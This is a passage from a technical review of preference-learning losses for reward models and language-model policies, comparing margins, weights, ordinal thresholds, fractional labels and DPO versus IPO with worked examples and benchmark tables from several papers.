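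The margin loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with k subtracted from the reward difference, so it assumes that each step up the scale adds a known amount to the log-odds. The gradient is still −0.5 at Δ = k and the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so the margin is not a target. The expression inside the logarithm is the Rao-Kupper probability of a win, with a separate threshold for each grade, but the loss has no term for the remaining probability.

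With weights, one "much better" counts as three votes of "slightly better", so the mixed panel's vote becomes 12 to 2 and Δ = log 6. The weights can also overturn a majority. If six raters find the first response slightly better and four find the second much better, the count is 6 to 12 and Δ = −0.69. This is sensible if grades measure how much people care, but it is a poor forecast of what the next person would choose. When every rater gives the same grade in the same direction, the weight doesn't change the minimiser. It then matters only because the network can't fit every pair exactly.

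Squared error on grades from −3 to 3 assumes equal steps, so moving from a tie to "slightly better" counts as much as moving from "better" to "much better". Its gradient also doesn't depend on how the grades are spread around their average. If half the raters declare a tie and half say "much better", the average grade is 1.5, the same as if half say "slightly better" and half say "better". The average losses are (Δ − 1.5)² + 2.25 for the first panel and (Δ − 1.5)² + 0.25 for the second. These differ only by a constant, so training treats the divided panel and the near-consensus identically. Cross-entropy also treats them identically if the grades map to equally spaced probabilities. With 0.5 for a tie and 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95 for the three grades, both panels have an average label of 0.725.

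### Margins and weights in practice

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, for ratings from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better or unsure", and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often the model gave the higher score to the response the rater preferred.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
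|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains were small, and tripling the margins added almost nothing. The margins also split the scores into two clusters, and larger margins did so more strongly. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this kind of change in the reward distribution.

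Meta later dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. For Llama 3, Meta trained reward models only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better", so a margin could have distinguished only those two grades.

These figures also put only loose bounds on the choice of fixed probabilities. Meta's final helpfulness model agreed with the rater on 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs, which is too low as an estimate of human agreement because the model also makes mistakes. Khorasani and colleagues' filtered figure of 96% for HelpSteer3 is too high. The range between the two includes 0.75, but also 0.65 and 0.9.

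In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) introduced the weighted loss and compared it with the other two. Three to five people graded each pair on the same six-point scale as in HelpSteer3-Preference. Agreement on the raw grades was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after they applied the HelpSteer3-Preference filter and removed the pairs whose resulting grade was zero. The table gives RewardBench scores for reward models trained from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the remaining pairs.

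| Starting model | Grade ignored | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same model, first trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 before it was trained on any comparisons, so only the weighted loss improved on that score. However, Wang and colleagues picked each model's best checkpoint by its RewardBench score, which makes a lead of about one point less reliable. The weighted loss also had no clear advantage when they used the same three losses to train policies with DPO. Those models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with margins of error of about 3 points.

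They explain the result by comparing loss values. If raters grade a response "much better" and the model gives it Δ = 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. They suggest that such a high loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from it. But the margin loss has a gradient of −0.88 for that pair, so training still raises Δ, and the weighted loss has a similar gradient of −0.81. The two losses differ much more when the model is badly wrong. At Δ = −3, the gradient is −1.00 for the margin loss and −2.86 for the weighted loss. The weighted loss therefore concentrates training on strong preferences that the model gets wrong, which are the judgements raters are least likely to have made by mistake.

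### Probabilities from quality margins

The fraction can also come from separate scores for the two responses. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) takes the difference m between the scores, sets the label to σ(γm), and trains with ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 0.3, a difference of 3 points gives a label of 0.71 and a difference of 9 points gives 0.94. Each pair has only one label, so the loss is lowest at Δ = γm.

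MMPO therefore assumes equal steps in log-odds, while 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 are equal steps in probability. Their log-odds are 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94, so the last step is two and a half times as large as the first.

Kim and colleagues chose γ by accuracy on validation pairs. Accuracy depends only on the sign of Δ, and every positive γ gives the targets the same signs, so this procedure can find a value that trains well, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are right.

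They tested the method on GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback, which run from 1 to 10, and on SHP, a collection of Reddit answers scored by upvotes and downvotes. The table gives MT-Bench scores for Gemma-7B. The third column shows the best result from three attempts at discarding pairs with small score differences before running DPO.

| Dataset | Before preference training | DPO | DPO without close pairs | MMPO |
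|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.07 | 7.53 |
| SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.08 | 7.23 |

DPO made the model worse on SHP, while MMPO improved it. Discarding close pairs recovered most of that gain on SHP but hurt performance on UltraFeedback. Conservative DPO, which softens every label by the same amount, scored 7.12 on UltraFeedback, below ordinary DPO. MMPO's benefit therefore seems to come from varying the label between pairs, although a different β might have helped conservative DPO.

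MMPO also halved the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.198 to 0.097, on comparisons from older preference datasets. Its effect on separate reward models was smaller. The average RewardBench score rose from 63.6 to 65.7 for the 2B model and from 73.3 to 74.6 for the 7B model, but the 7B model's reasoning score fell from 70.2 to 64.1.

### Thresholds on the reward difference

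Ordinal regression avoids assigning a number to each grade. Its best-known form, the ordered logit model, treats a grade as a range of reward differences. A rater perceives Δ plus a random error, and the grade depends on where the perceived difference falls on a line divided by thresholds. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the perceived difference is below a threshold ζ with probability σ(ζ − Δ). The probability of a grade that lies between thresholds a and b is therefore

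σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ).

A seven-point scale needs six thresholds. The table shows the probabilities when Δ = 1 and the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

| Grade | Perceived difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Second much better | below −3 | 0.018 |
| Second better | −3 to −1.5 | 0.058 |
| Second slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.107 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 |
| First slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.245 |
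| First better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.258 |
| First much better | above 3 | 0.119 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded grade. Training fits the thresholds together with the reward model, so the spacing of the grades is learned from the data. A single threshold at 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model, and two thresholds at −α and α give the Rao-Kupper model of ties.

With these thresholds fixed, the model distinguishes the two panels that squared error did not distinguish. It fits Δ = 1.97 to the panel split between ties and "much better", and Δ = 1.60 to the panel split between "slightly better" and "better". But a single Δ still can't describe the first panel properly. At Δ = 1.97, the model gives "better" the highest probability, 0.35, although nobody in the panel chose that grade.

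*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) addresses such disagreement by applying the ordered scale to individual responses rather than to comparisons. Its reward model predicts a probability for every possible rating of a response, and the chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. The predicted distribution for a controversial response can have two peaks, which a single score cannot represent.

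Afsharrad and colleagues apply ordinal regression to pairs of responses, and also try an all-threshold loss. This loss turns each grade into six yes-or-no questions, one per threshold, about whether the difference between the responses lies above that threshold. It sums the cross-entropy over all six, so missing by three grades gives a larger loss than missing by one.

### Growth and symmetry of the thresholds

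When the thresholds are learned, training can lower the loss by scaling up the rewards and thresholds together. Suppose a pair has Δ = 1 and its grade covers the range from 0.5 to 1.5. The model gives that grade a probability of 0.245. Multiplying all rewards and thresholds by 4 puts Δ = 4 between thresholds of 2 and 6 and raises the probability to 0.762, and multiplying by 10 instead raises it to 0.987. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if some solution places every training pair inside the correct range, scaling it up always lowers the loss, which approaches zero without reaching a minimum. Cross-entropy on unanimous binary labels has no minimum at finite rewards for the same reason.

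The theorem doesn't apply if identical pairs receive different grades, because no solution can then place them all correctly. But a large network can come close to memorising a dataset with one grade per pair. In the experiments, the thresholds kept growing throughout training unless the loss included a penalty of a constant λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. With λ = 0.1 or λ = 1, the thresholds settled, and so did the rewards, because enlarging the rewards alone would move pairs out of their ranges. The penalty therefore helps set the scale of the rewards, and changing λ may require a new β in policy training.

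By a second theorem, the thresholds must be symmetric around zero if raters judge a pair the same way in either order. Let ζₖ be the lower threshold for grade k in favour of the first response, and ζ₋ₖ the upper threshold for the same grade in favour of the second. The first response receives grade k or higher with probability σ(Δ − ζₖ). If we swap the responses, Δ becomes −Δ, and the same response, now in second place, receives grade k or higher with probability σ(ζ₋ₖ + Δ). If order doesn't affect the raters, these probabilities are equal for every Δ, so ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ. This is the sign-flip constraint applied to thresholds, and imposing it reduces the number to learn from six to three.

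Real raters may not meet the symmetry condition. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, which wouldn't violate symmetry, or that raters may favour whichever response they read last, which would. Even if raters do favour the later response, symmetric thresholds may be the better choice for a reward model, which should measure the responses, not the effect of their order.

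### Benchmark results for learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. They compared three kinds of ordinal regression against fixed probabilities, margins and weights. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy, with the best result in each row in bold.

| Dataset and base model | Margin | Weight | Fixed probability | Symmetric thresholds | Asymmetric thresholds | All-threshold loss |
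|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | **0.843** | 0.809 | 0.820 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 0.749 | **0.800** | 0.694 | 0.779 | 0.767 | 0.783 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 0.768 | 0.781 | **0.807** | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.792 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | **0.807** | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 0.727 | **0.756** | 0.699 | 0.749 | 0.704 | 0.687 |
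| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | **0.764** | 0.685 | 0.674 |

Symmetric thresholds came first in three of the six rows. Their average over all six is 0.785, compared with 0.768 for weights, 0.754 for margins and 0.738 for fixed probabilities. On RM-Bench, another public test of reward models, they came first in four of six cases. The all-threshold loss and the margin loss each came first in one. Symmetric thresholds beat asymmetric ones in five of six cases on both benchmarks.

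Each figure comes from one random seed, so it is hard to know how much of a gap is chance. Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments with corrupted labels give some idea. They retrained the Llama model on HelpSteer2 after moving a share of the grades up or down by one step. RewardBench accuracy was 0.808 with 75% of the grades moved and 0.846 with all of them moved. More corruption shouldn't help, so differences of three or four points may be chance. Symmetric thresholds look like a good default, but most of their individual wins and losses are too small to rule out chance.

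Each shift in the grades was equally likely to go up or down, so the errors cancel on average except at the two ends of the scale. The paper treats the stability under these shifts as evidence that learned thresholds absorb raters' systematic biases, but the shifts don't represent raters who consistently exaggerate. The thresholds can move to compensate if all raters exaggerate, but if only some do, as when one vendor's raters use stronger grades than another's, a single set of thresholds will fit neither group well. Separate thresholds for each group would be a natural extension.

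Replacing grades with random ones lowered accuracy more, from 0.843 to 0.804 when a quarter of the grades were random, to 0.757 when half were, and to 0.532 when all were.

### Predicting the grade itself

An ordinal model can predict both which response a rater will prefer and how strongly. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the Llama model with symmetric thresholds predicted 29.7% of grades exactly and 72.5% within one level. On validation pairs from HelpSteer3, the figures were about 55% and 85%.

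According to Wang and colleagues, 22% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 have a grade of 0 and 33% have a grade of 1 or −1. A baseline that predicts 0 for every pair would therefore be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The model improves on these figures by about 8 and 17 percentage points respectively, so it has learned something about preference strength, though its exact predictions are still usually wrong.

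Afsharrad and colleagues also asked whether one could train an ordinary reward model first and fit thresholds to its reward differences afterwards.

| Training method | Exact grade | Within one level | Mean error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds learned with the rewards | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| Fixed probability, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
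| Weight, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |

They conclude that joint training is essential. But all three of the later fits did worse than predicting 0 every time, which suggests a problem with the fitting. They fitted the thresholds to the same pairs they had used to train the reward models. A network usually separates its training pairs more cleanly than new ones, so thresholds that suit the training pairs may be wrong for new ones. For the margin model, accuracy within one level was 77.8% on the training pairs and 48.7% on the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds to a separate set of pairs would have been a fairer test.

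### The mean error margin

Afsharrad and colleagues report that ordinal regression makes a reward model's mistakes smaller. They measure this by the error margin, which is the reward difference between two responses when the model scores the worse one higher. On RewardBench, a Llama model trained with plain Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2 made 433 errors with a mean margin of 3.827. The ordinal model with symmetric thresholds made 282 errors with a mean margin of 0.501. The paper describes the drop in mean margin as an 87% reduction in severity.

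The two means may not be in the same units, because rescaling a model's rewards changes its error margins but not its rankings. Nothing in the Bradley-Terry model's loss limited the size of its rewards, while the penalty on the thresholds kept the other model's rewards small. Afsharrad and colleagues show that an ordinal model's rewards also diverge without this penalty. Bradley-Terry rewards can cover a wide range in practice. Those of the best model in HelpSteer2-Preference ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

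If the plain model's rewards were on a scale 7.6 times as large as the ordinal model's, that alone would explain the entire difference in the mean error margin. A fair comparison would divide each error margin by a typical reward difference from the same model, which the paper doesn't do. The paper also reports that the plain model's errors reached 20, while none of the ordinal model's exceeded about 2.5. But a model trained with the same method on HelpSteer3 scored chosen responses at roughly 0 to 2 and rejected ones at −1 to −2, so 2.5 is a large error on that scale. The fall in the number of errors doesn't depend on the reward scale, so it is better evidence that the grades helped.

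### Strength without numerical grades

If raters don't share a scale for preference strength, it may be safer to use only the order of the strengths. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. The reward difference for the pair with the weaker preference becomes the margin for the other pair. Training treats that margin as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its ranking of the weaker pair.

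*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to longer rankings and to signals that raters give without being asked, such as how long they take to decide. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. But some raters are faster than others and some texts take longer to read, so a time of 20 seconds doesn't always indicate the same strength of preference. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within a group, such as the judgements of one rater, and uses only their order.

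For two comparisons in which the first preference is stronger, the model gives the observed ranking a probability of

exp(Δ₁)/(exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) + 1) × σ(Δ₂).

Each Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with no reward difference. This comparison always ranks last, which pushes both differences above zero. If Δ₁ = 2 and Δ₂ = 1, the probability is 0.49, and swapping the values gives 0.22. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to σ(Δ), the Bradley-Terry model.

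In simulations where response times reflected preference strength, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. Real response times didn't help. The raters had also been filling in strengths, categories and written reasons, so the recorded times included much more than the choice itself. Ranking pairs by stated strength ("slight" or "clear") raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while ranking them by how many of the four raters agreed raised it by 3.0 points.

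A control run with random rankings also beat three epochs of Bradley-Terry training on MultiPref's test pairs, so part of the benefit there comes from the form of the loss. That gain didn't extend to RewardBench 2, where only informative rankings helped. Agreement draws on four people's judgements of each pair, so it is less noisy than one person's grade. For datasets with several raters per pair, the number who agree may therefore be more useful than the grades they give.

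## How the losses behave during training

The minimisers in the earlier sections describe where training would end with unlimited labels and time. In practice, training stops earlier and usually has one label per pair, so the result also depends on how strongly each loss pushes Δ during training.

### Gradients and curvature

For a recorded win, cross-entropy has a gradient of σ(Δ) − 1, and squared loss with a target of 1 has a gradient of 2(Δ − 1). A negative gradient raises Δ. The last column shows a truncated squared loss, which equals the squared loss below the target and zero above it. *Generalized Preference Optimization* takes this loss from older work on classification.

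| Δ | Cross-entropy | Squared loss | Truncated squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.993 | −12 | −12 |
| 0 | −0.500 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.047 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.0025 | 10 | 0 |

Cross-entropy keeps raising Δ indefinitely, but its gradient shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly. Under plain gradient descent on a single pair, each further unit of Δ takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Optimisers such as Adam can undo much of this slowdown because they divide each gradient by its typical recent size.

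The squared loss pulls Δ back when it overshoots the target. With a target of 1, the downward pull at Δ = 3 is twice as strong as the upward push at Δ = 0, even though the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. *Generalized Preference Optimization* argues that a loss's shape at large Δ determines how close the policy stays to its reference. Losses that reach zero or rise again keep it closer than losses with a slowly fading tail, so the same β can constrain the policy more under one loss than under another.

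The squared logit loss is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose a pair with Δ = 0.847 is mistakenly labeled 0.001. Under cross-entropy, the gradient is 0.699, and its size can never exceed 1. Under the squared logit loss, the target is −6.907 and the gradient is 15.5, enough to outweigh many correct labels in the same batch.

Curvature limits how large a training step can be. Plain gradient descent on one pair diverges when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere, while cross-entropy's never exceeds 0.25, so the squared loss needs steps at least eight times smaller to be safe. In policy training, Δ equals βρ, where ρ is the difference in log-probability ratios. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) shows that DPO's gradient with respect to ρ is at most β and its curvature at most β²/4. The squared loss's curvature also scales with β², so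 the factor of eight remains.

### When every recorded preference agrees

The best policy's log-odds for one response over another are the reference policy's log-odds plus Δ/β. If everyone prefers the first response, cross-entropy keeps falling as Δ grows, so the best Δ is infinite and the reference policy's log-odds no longer matter. Azar and colleagues use this to argue that DPO's regularization towards the reference policy weakens as preferences become more one-sided, and vanishes when they are unanimous.

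IPO's target is a finite increase in the preferred response's log-odds over the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the preferred response 1% of the two responses' combined probability and β = 1, the target increase is 0.5, which raises that share to 1.6%. DPO's loss keeps falling as the share approaches 100%, whatever the value of β.

Labels for a pair are often unanimous only because few people judged it. Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in such a small sample. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues also object that log-odds count small increases near 100% as much as larger increases near 50%. For example, raising a preference from 99% to 99.3% adds about as much to Δ as raising it from 50% to 60%.

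A separate reward model may help keep the policy close to the reference. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so it never reaches the infinite rewards that its labels imply. The policy then trains on finite rewards, and the penalty for leaving the reference still has an effect. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection, although stopping training early can provide some of it.

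In 2024, Azar and colleagues illustrated the argument with simulated choices among three actions. Each policy consisted of three adjustable scores. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps with Adam and repeated the training with ten random seeds. In the first dataset, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. DPO moved all the probability to A at every β they tried, while IPO kept some on the other actions when β was large. Solving IPO's least-squares problem with a uniform reference policy gives A a probability of 96% at β = 0.1 and 45% at β = 1.

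The second experiment included an action, C, that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO reduced C's probability to zero at every β, while IPO reduced it by an amount that depended on β. But the dataset they describe contains only one win for A over B and one for B over A. C doesn't appear in it, so neither loss could change C's score. Their description probably omits a comparison that C lost. If C lost once to B, DPO would drive its probability to zero, while IPO would leave it at 23% for β = 1 and 0.3% for β = 0.1.

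These policies could fit every comparison separately. A large language model that memorises its training pairs might behave similarly, but the experiments don't show what happens when a model shares information across pairs. The four-action example has other problems, described earlier.

### A summarisation run that collapsed

Agarwal and colleagues compared the two losses on summarizing Reddit posts, using pairs of summaries that people had judged. They started with a T5 language model with 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned on the preferred summaries, and trained it for 20,000 steps with 32 pairs per step. They added a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005, to help keep the model close to its starting point.

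The experiments combined each loss with two base policies. One was the starting model, which gives DPO when combined with logistic loss and IPO when combined with squared loss. The other was a uniform policy, which cancels out and leaves only the trained model's log-probabilities. The experiments tested β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Logistic loss did best at 0.1, while squared loss did about equally well at all three values, and its reported results use 0.5. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the trained model's summaries with the starting model's at regular intervals.

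Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. The logistic runs peaked near 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared runs stayed close to their best level until the end. With squared loss, using the starting model as the base policy gave consistently better summaries than using the uniform policy. With logistic loss, the choice of base policy made little difference when the summaries were compared with the starting model's. When the two logistic versions were compared with each other, the judge slightly favoured the uniform version early on and the DPO version, which uses the starting model as its base, after about 5,000 steps, but by then both had collapsed.

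The table gives their measurements at the end of training. The third column is the value of ρ, averaged over the last batch.

| Loss | Base policy | Average ρ | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Starting model | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | Uniform | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | Starting model | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | Uniform | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The two logistic runs made the average preferred summary about e⁷³ times as likely as the rejected one, relative to the base policy. Multiplying the exponent by β = 0.1 gives Δ = 7.3, or a predicted preference of 99.9%, which is far too confident for most pairs of summaries.

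The figure for squared loss is harder to interpret. With β = 0.5, a ρ of 4.7 gives Δ = 2.3, well above the target of 1. Even if every pair had the right sign, the average loss on that batch would be at least 1.8, compared with 1 at the start of DPO-style training, when Δ = 0. The figure in the table may therefore come from a run with a different β. At β = 0.1, Δ would be 0.47, which is more plausible. Either way, the logistic runs moved much further from their starting point.

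The learning rate schedule and the judge's instructions limit how far the result extends. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps and then stayed constant, and the logistic runs peaked just as it levelled off. A lower rate or an earlier stop might have avoided the collapse. Gemini's instructions also specified "very short and high quality" summaries, so the scores partly measure length. But the same judge scored the summaries for both losses, and a loss that still works after long training is useful when it isn't clear when to stop.

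### Softened labels or curvature

Agarwal and colleagues credit the squared loss's constant curvature with preventing the vanishing penalty, following the argument described earlier. Asadi and colleagues instead credit IPO's softened label. They argue that conservative DPO, which combines softened labels with cross-entropy, would prevent the problem just as well.

The measured curvatures don't show why Δ grew, because they follow from the values of Δ. Cross-entropy's curvature at Δ = 7.3 is 0.00066 however Δ reached that value. A label of 1 is enough to explain the growth, since the gradient is then negative at every Δ. With a label of 0.731, the gradient at Δ = 7.3 would be 0.268, which would move Δ back towards 1.

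A third kind of run in Agarwal and colleagues' set-up, using cross-entropy with each winner labelled 0.731 and each loser 0.269, would distinguish between the explanations. For a single label, this loss has its minimum at Δ = 1, the same as the squared loss, and the two minimisers remain close when people disagree.

| Share preferring the first response | Δ from squared loss, target 1 | Δ from cross-entropy, softened labels |
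|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.569 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

The two runs would have nearly the same target reward differences, but over this range the curvature would be 0.20 to 0.25 for cross-entropy and 2 for squared loss. If the cross-entropy run stayed stable, soft labels would be enough to prevent collapse, but if it collapsed, curvature would be the better explanation. A fourth run could use squared loss with a target of 7.3 to test whether large reward differences damage the policy even when the curvature is high. The learning rate would need to be tuned separately for each run, and all runs should use the same β.

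Neither paper reports such an experiment. The gradients favour Asadi and colleagues' explanation of the runaway Δ, but they don't guarantee that softened labels would preserve summary quality. Curvature could still matter near the target, where a flatter loss lets noise move Δ further.

Earlier results also give little evidence that squared loss is better in general. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) reported that several losses, including logistic and squared, reached similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference once β was tuned for each. They also performed similarly on a summarisation task. The best β could differ a lot between losses, as expected from their different tails.

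Low curvature comes partly from the data rather than from a defect in the loss. When Δ = 6, almost every choice goes the same way, so each one provides little evidence about whether Δ is 5 or 7. Estimating Δ with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 independent choices when Δ = 0 and about 1,600 when Δ = 6. Squared loss on the same choices estimates 2η − 1, and converting that estimate to log-odds gives the same uncertainty about Δ.

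*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves error bounds for policies trained with both choices and ratings. For known methods that use only choices, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. With accurate ratings, it grows only polynomially, because ratings measure the size of the reward difference directly. The proof assumes that the ratings equal the true reward difference plus normally distributed noise. Squared loss is also the natural loss for this kind of noise.

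### Both probabilities can fall

Training can make both responses less likely even when Δ is finite. Asadi and colleagues point out that each loss constrains only the ratio of the two probabilities. They give an example with β = 1 and a label of 10/11, where the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the other response 0.01. The loss is at its minimum when the ratio is 10 times its reference value of 2, so the first probability must be 20 times the second.

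| | Preferred response | Other response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Both rise | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Both fall | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

The last two rows fit the label equally well. (Asadi and colleagues give 0.0002 as the final value, which appears to be an error, since it would make the ratio 5.) Both probabilities can approach zero without changing the loss, as long as their ratio stays at 20. The squared loss with the same target has the same solutions.

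This freedom is harmless in a separate reward model, because adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the predicted preference. But a policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so any probability the two responses lose goes to others that the raters may never have seen. Agarwal and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected summaries fell during training. They fell sharply under the logistic loss, where the rejected ones fell faster, and more mildly under the squared loss.

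This is consistent with Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique best policy, because the proof requires the training data to cover every response that the reference policy can produce. Their appendix gives a counterexample with three actions, where the data compare only the first two. IPO then fixes the ratio of those two probabilities, but the third action can take any share of the total. Language models can produce far more responses than any dataset contains, so most of their probability is on responses that, like the third action, the data never compare.

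Asadi and colleagues therefore add a penalty to DPO on how each pair's probabilities move together. One version penalises the square of the sum of the two log-probability ratios, to encourage a rise in one to match a fall in the other. If that sum is exactly zero in the example above, the probabilities become 0.063 and 0.0032. Another version keeps the sum of the probabilities near its original value, which gives 0.0286 and 0.0014.

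One paper tested the penalties on Zephyr-7B, using UltraFeedback and asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet which responses were more helpful. The version with log-probability ratios did better than DPO and the better of the two penalties. But the paper cautions that the best model often isn't the one that most increases the preferred response's probability, because some unseen responses may be better. Preventing collapse matters more than keeping every probability above its starting value.

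### One target for weak and strong preferences

Rho objects that IPO's fixed target gives every pair the same reward difference, Δ = 1/2, which overstates weak preferences and understates strong ones. This is true if the network fits each recorded label exactly. If the network pools many binary labels for similar pairs, Δ approaches η − 1/2, and IPO understates weak preferences too.

| Share preferring the first response | Log-odds | IPO, one label fitted exactly | IPO, many labels pooled |
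|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.5 | 0.49 |

Fractional targets resolve part of the objection, because IPO no longer gives weak preferences the same target as strong ones. If the target is half the centred label, a single label of 0.6 gives Δ = 0.1 and a single label of 0.99 gives Δ = 0.49. The second value is still far below the log-odds of 0.99. Cross-entropy on the same labels would recover the log-odds in both cases if the labels are accurate probabilities.

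Rho's alternative, Margin Adaptive DPO, first trains a reward model, then uses that model's reward differences to weight each pair in the DPO loss. When the difference is below a chosen threshold, the weight enlarges the policy's target instead of matching it to the log-odds, because Rho considers weak preferences the most informative. For example, if the true reward difference is 1 and the multiplier is 3, the target is Δ = 3, which turns a 73% preference into a 95% one. The method can therefore overstate weak preferences much more than IPO does.

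Above the threshold, the weights are supposed to shrink the target for Δ. Rho's formula multiplies the reward difference by a number below 1, but the weights as defined don't produce this smaller target. That would take very large weights on the rare records in which a much worse response won. The method gives these records only ordinary weight, to keep training stable, so Δ stays high. With a threshold of 7, a true difference of 8 and a multiplier of 0.5, the formula gives a target of 4, but the weighted loss has its minimum at 7.98. The smaller weights on ordinary wins still slow training on easy pairs, which may be how this part of the method helps.

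Rho tested Margin Adaptive DPO with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, choosing β from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A language model compared each pair of summaries in both orders, and a win counted only if the model chose the same summary both times. The table shows Margin Adaptive DPO's wins minus its losses across a range of sampling temperatures. The last method it was compared with, β-DPO, adjusts β for each batch of training pairs.

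| Rival | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| IPO | 64.8 to 68.0 points |
| DPO | 30.9 to 35.0 points |
| β-DPO | 2.2 to 11.3 points |

Enlarging weak preferences produced most of the improvement. That change alone put the model 80 to 83 points ahead of the starting model, compared with 42 to 45 for DPO. Dampening strong preferences alone gave a lead of 48 to 52 points. Accurate reward differences therefore weren't the best targets for this policy, although enlarging only the weak ones may resemble training with a lower β on those pairs.

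IPO appears to have done worse than DPO here, although the larger margin over IPO isn't a direct comparison of the two. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite on summaries from the same source, but the two experiments differed in model size, training length, range of β and judge. The results suggest that squared loss can prevent collapse in a long training run but restrain the model too much in another setting.

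### The two losses on the same fractional labels

A fair test would use identical fractional labels for both losses. Sun and colleagues came close by training policies on the same reward-model scores with either a squared loss or a divergence that has cross-entropy's gradient. The divergence did better in their main comparisons, and a squared-loss run broke down during training. Both losses had finite targets, so high curvature did not guarantee stability.

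In the runs that generated responses during training, the policy trained with cross-entropy gained reward faster and moved away from its reference more slowly than the one trained with the squared loss. A difference in the gradients is one possible reason. When training compares several responses to a prompt, cross-entropy multiplies each response's update by the difference between the probability computed from the policy's rewards and the one computed from the target scores, which always lies between −1 and 1. The squared loss uses the error in the reward itself, which has no limit.

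The advantage nearly disappeared when the scores came from a reward model that Sun and colleagues had trained on the preference data, instead of from the judge that evaluated the policies. Policies trained with either loss then beat the starting 8B model in 57.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts. For the 70B model, the win rates were 52.9% with cross-entropy and 52.6% with squared loss. The learned reward kept rising while the judge's score fell, so the quality of the labels mattered more than the choice of loss.

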